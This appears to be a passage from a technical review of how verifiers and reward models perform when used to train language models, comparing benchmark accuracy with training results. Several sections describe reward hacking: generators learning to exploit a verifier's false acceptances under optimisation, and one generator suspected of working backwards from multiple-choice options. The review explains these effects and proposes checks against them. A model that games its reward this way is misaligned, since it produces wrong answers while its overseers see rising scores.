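In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three reward models that also appear in the RewardBench 2 results, which allows another comparison. All three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and learned from the same preference data. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge chat replies and report a win rate.

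| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | MATH500 after training | AlpacaEval 2 after training | Arena-Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 80.0 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 78.6 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| *Generator before training* | | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |

A lead of about nine points on the benchmark corresponded to a lead of seven on AlpacaEval 2 and no lead on the other two tests. The reward model from the generator's own family had no clear advantage either.

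The same 8-billion-parameter reward model helped much less with a generator that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, and the average score on five mathematics contests rose only from 35.2 to 36.0. The average reached 38.8 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions in writing, and 41.9 when Qwen3-32B was the judge. They conclude that the top rank on RewardBench 2 doesn't carry over to training. The judges also differ from the reward model in size, family and method, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

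Even a large difference in a verifier's accuracy may have no effect on the generator trained with it. Showing Qwen3-32B the reference answer made its verdicts about 16 points more accurate, but the generator trained with it scored 41.2, slightly lower than without the reference.

### The Principia experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues also found a case where the choice of verifier mattered a lot. They built the Principia Collection, about 249,000 synthetic mathematics and physics problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. These answers are hard to check because a correct one can take many forms.

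They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these problems with three reference-based verifiers, and repeated the training on DeepScaleR, a set of contest problems with mostly simple answers. The last two columns give the average over eight tests, which was 13.3 before training.

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (a program) | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
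| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The agreement figures come from 168 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed. Exactly one of them was right each time, so math-verify's 6% is the remainder after o3's 94%. Math-verify would score far higher on ordinary answers.

Surprisingly, training with general-verifier left the generator worse than it started, even though general-verifier matched human judgments on these answers far more often than math-verify did. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training.

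The kind of mistake a verifier makes probably matters more than the number of mistakes. Rejecting right answers slows learning, but accepting wrong ones rewards them, so training makes them more common. The paper's examples of math-verify's failures are all right answers that it rejected, such as −4*in* where the reference was −4*ni*. The published precision and recall imply that general-verifier accepted 14 of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the set, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted two. The trained model's score on the AIME 2024 contest fell from 12.5 to 0.4, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

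The three verifiers gave similar results on DeepScaleR, so a test on simple answers would have given little reason to prefer one. An evaluator should test a verifier on the answer types in the planned training data and report how often it accepts wrong answers of each type.

### Rewarding the process as well as the answer

A verifier can match every final answer correctly and still be a poor source of rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same generator on different sets of questions. It averaged 25.2 after training on multiple-choice questions alone, where the letter is trivial to check, compared with 31.2 after training on numerical answers and 31.8 after training on Principia. They suspect that the generator trained on multiple-choice questions learned to work backwards from the options.

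Wang and colleagues, who built PRIME, tried a stricter reward:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the final answer is right}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{the derivation is sound}].$$

The generator gets a reward of 1 only if both conditions hold. Adding the second condition raised Qwen3-14B-Base's average over seven tests from 43.2 to 47.1, with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier in both cases.

Most of the improvement was in contest mathematics, where three tests rose by seven to nine points. MMLU-Pro rose by only 0.8, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, fell from 41.3 to 31.6. The smaller Qwen3-8B-Base gained 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.1 on SuperGPQA. Each setting had only one training run, so the drop may be due to chance, but the evidence that a process reward helps outside mathematics is weak.

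Wang and colleagues also report that a verifier's accuracy on PRIME predicts training results, with an $R^2$ of 0.937 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.920 for the 14-billion-parameter one. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in training results explained by a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores.) Each figure is based on only five verifiers, so the 95% interval for 0.937 is wide, from about 0.34 to almost 1.

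They also trained both models with math-verify but left it out of the fit. Adding it reduces $R^2$ to 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger one. Math-verify was the weakest of the six verifiers on PRIME, yet training the smaller model with it gave better results than training with CompassVerifier-32B or Qwen3-4B. Four of the five verifiers in the fit are general models from two families, so almost any test of general ability might have predicted the results just as well.

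### What optimisation does to an accurate verifier

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to its rare errors, and optimising against its scores makes those errors more likely to turn up. Suppose 0.5% of a generator's solutions to a hard question are wrong but score higher than any right solution. A pool of 16 candidates contains at least one of these 8% of the time, and a pool of 400 contains at least one 87% of the time.

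Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the generator. A common method maximises the average verifier score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its original behaviour. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of solution $y$ and $s(y)$ is its score, the best possible generator by this measure has

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

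In this invented example, the verifier accepts any solution that scores above 0.5, and is right about 99.5% of the original solutions:

| Kind of solution | Score | Share before training | Share with β = 0.1 | Share with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 60% | 97.8% | 0.5% |
| Wrong, with a low score | 0.1 | 39.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Wrong, with a very high score | 1.0 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 99.5% |

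Training with the larger penalty raises accuracy from 60% to 98%, while training with the smaller one raises the average score but makes almost every solution wrong. Real training usually stops long before this point, and an error that never occurs in the generator's samples can't become more common. But Pan and colleagues note that even small changes of wording create text the reward model has never seen, so there are many places where such errors could go unnoticed.

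Frick and colleagues chose 32 responses per prompt for PPE partly because picking the best of 32 shifts the output about as far as typical training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This may no longer hold, because some recent training puts little or no penalty on moving away from the starting model. Yin and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Aggarwal and colleagues set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0 or 0.001.

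The amount of training may also explain why general-verifier did harm in the Principia run but not in other experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues used it in a separate run on 3,000 hard-to-check mathematics problems, where it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 35.2 to 37.7. Yin and colleagues used it on questions from many fields, and the MATH500 score rose by six points. The Principia run could sample up to about 8 million solutions, compared with at most 256,000 in the 3,000-problem run and 61,000 in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Training length isn't the whole explanation, because the DeepScaleR run had the same maximum length as the Principia run and went well.

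Failures under optimisation have appeared in several fields:

- **Coding.** On PPE's programming problems, many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew. In pairs of one right and one wrong program, internLM2-7B-Reward picked the right one only 44% of the time, although it managed 67% on MMLU-Pro.
- **Mathematics and physics.** Athene-RM-8B picked the right solution in 71% of PPE's MATH pairs. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with it, the contest average fell from 35.2 to 29.8, and the score on physics problems fell from 15.6 to 13.2.
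- **Chat.** Training with the same reward model raised the win rate in creative writing from 6.9% to 15.8%, but lowered it on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 6.4% to 4.3%.

An evaluator can check for this with little effort by plotting Best-of-N accuracy against N in each domain. PPE reports both the curve's highest point and its value at 32 candidates. If the value at 32 is lower, the extra candidates lowered accuracy. In training, the evaluator needs a second judge that doesn't supply the reward, because the reward would also rise steadily if the generator were learning to exploit the verifier. The rising reward curves that Wang and colleagues present as evidence of stable training therefore don't rule out exploitation.

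### Stronger generators and the headroom they leave

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, headroom on MMLU-Pro was 35 points for the weakest generator and 18 for the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B. That model is no longer strong, since the 14-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained does slightly better with a single answer, at 69.6%.

As generators improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the remaining headroom. If majority voting scores 90% and 3% of the keyed answers are wrong, up to three of the remaining ten points may come from questions that the generator answered correctly but the key marks wrong. A verifier can gain those points only by choosing the wrong answer that matches the key.

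Aggarwal and colleagues found that oracle accuracy was also the limit when the generator was asked to combine its candidates into a new answer, because the model couldn't build a right answer from only wrong ones.

Removing the answer options restores some headroom. On mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9% without the options, and Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. PrincipiaBench has only open-answer questions of this kind, so it is more useful than multiple choice for strong generators. But models newer than o3 may already have reduced that headroom, and PrincipiaBench covers only mathematics, physics and engineering, so law and history need their own open questions.

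A strong generator also makes errors that are harder to catch, and there may be no stronger model to check them. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results with a 32-billion-parameter judge and a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. When they trained the small model to judge its own solutions, its accuracy as a judge barely improved, and the generator scored slightly lower than with the untrained judge (37.8 compared with 38.8). Both scores are above the starting point of 35.2, so a verifier can help without being larger than the generator. Whether this is true for a frontier model is an open question.

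Skill at judging one model's solutions may not help with another's. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of the 32-billion-parameter judge on solutions from different models, then used each copy to train Qwen3-1.7B. Each copy got better at judging the kind of solutions it had trained on. With the original judge, Qwen3-1.7B's contest average was 41.9. It was 43.4 with the copy trained on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, but only 41.1 and 40.4 with the copies trained on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

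The benefit of matching the generator is uncertain because most of the matched copy's lead over the untrained judge comes from one contest, HMMT 2024. The matched copy led to a score of 33.3 there and the untrained judge to 26.7, but these scores appear to come from single attempts at 30 questions rather than averages over 16 attempts. Without that contest, the matched copy's lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, while the mismatched copies still trail the untrained judge by about a point.

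### Fields without reference answers

When a generator trained with a verifier improves in a new field, the verifier may have transferred, meaning that it judged the new field well. The generator may instead have applied something it learned in another field, which is not transfer of the verifier.

Yin and colleagues separated the source of the prompts from the source of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, drawn from mathematics, chat, or questions in many fields that had reference answers. The reward came from either a reference-based verifier or the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which scored responses without a reference answer.

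| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None* | *No training* | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

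The mathematics verifier was a program that compares final answers. It can't judge code, yet training with it raised the coding score by 24 points. The generator must have transferred what it learned from mathematics to coding, so the improvement isn't evidence that the program could supply rewards for coding.

The PRIME results are similar. Training with math-verify raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 31.8% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, and training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 66.1%. Training with math-verify therefore gave nearly all of the improvement that training with GPT-OSS-120B did, although math-verify contains no information about any of the benchmark's 14 subjects.

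Mathematics and coding improved by similar amounts under every combination in the table, even with chat prompts and no reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may partly measure correctness. Alternatively, a base model may already have these abilities, and many kinds of reward may bring them out. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the HumanEval score to 83.5, as high as training on 5,000 did, which fits the second explanation. Training with a reward unrelated to correctness would help distinguish the two explanations.

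Chat results depended much more on the reward. AlpacaEval 2 scores never passed 35.1 with a verifier, but reached 61.2 with the reward model on chat prompts. Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same pattern. A verifier that checks only final answers therefore seems a poor reward for open-ended work, even when its training questions cover many fields.

But these chat scores measure what another language model prefers. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 61.2 fell to 21.9 and the 29.9 for mathematics training fell to 8.9. The order stayed the same, so the ranking is fairly robust. Neither judge had a reference to check against, and a reply can win while giving wrong legal or medical advice. To show that a verifier works on legal memos, an evaluator needs to have lawyers mark a sample of memos without seeing the verifier's scores, then compare their marks with those scores.

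### Claims and the tests they need

| Claim | Result usually offered | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| "It picks better answers in many fields" | A higher average on MMLU-Pro | Gain over majority voting in each field, with the user's generator and number of candidates |
| "It works in fields it never trained on" | Good scores on new questions from its training fields | Leave the field, and related ones, out of training |
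| "It checks reasoning" | Agreement with final-answer labels | Solutions with right answers and flawed derivations |
| "A higher benchmark score means a better reward" | A correlation across a handful of verifiers | Train one generator with many verifiers, including a simple program, using several seeds |
| "It is safe to train against" | Accuracy on ordinary solutions, or a rising reward curve | Accuracy as N grows, and a separate judge of the generator's output throughout training |
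| "It works with the latest models" | Results on small open generators | Solutions from the latest models, on questions they often get wrong |
| "It generalises, because the model trained with it improved everywhere" | Higher scores for that model in other fields | Score the verifier directly in those fields, and train a second model with a simpler reward |
| "It works without reference answers" | Multiple-choice scores, or chat win rates | Experts mark real written work without seeing the verifier's scores |
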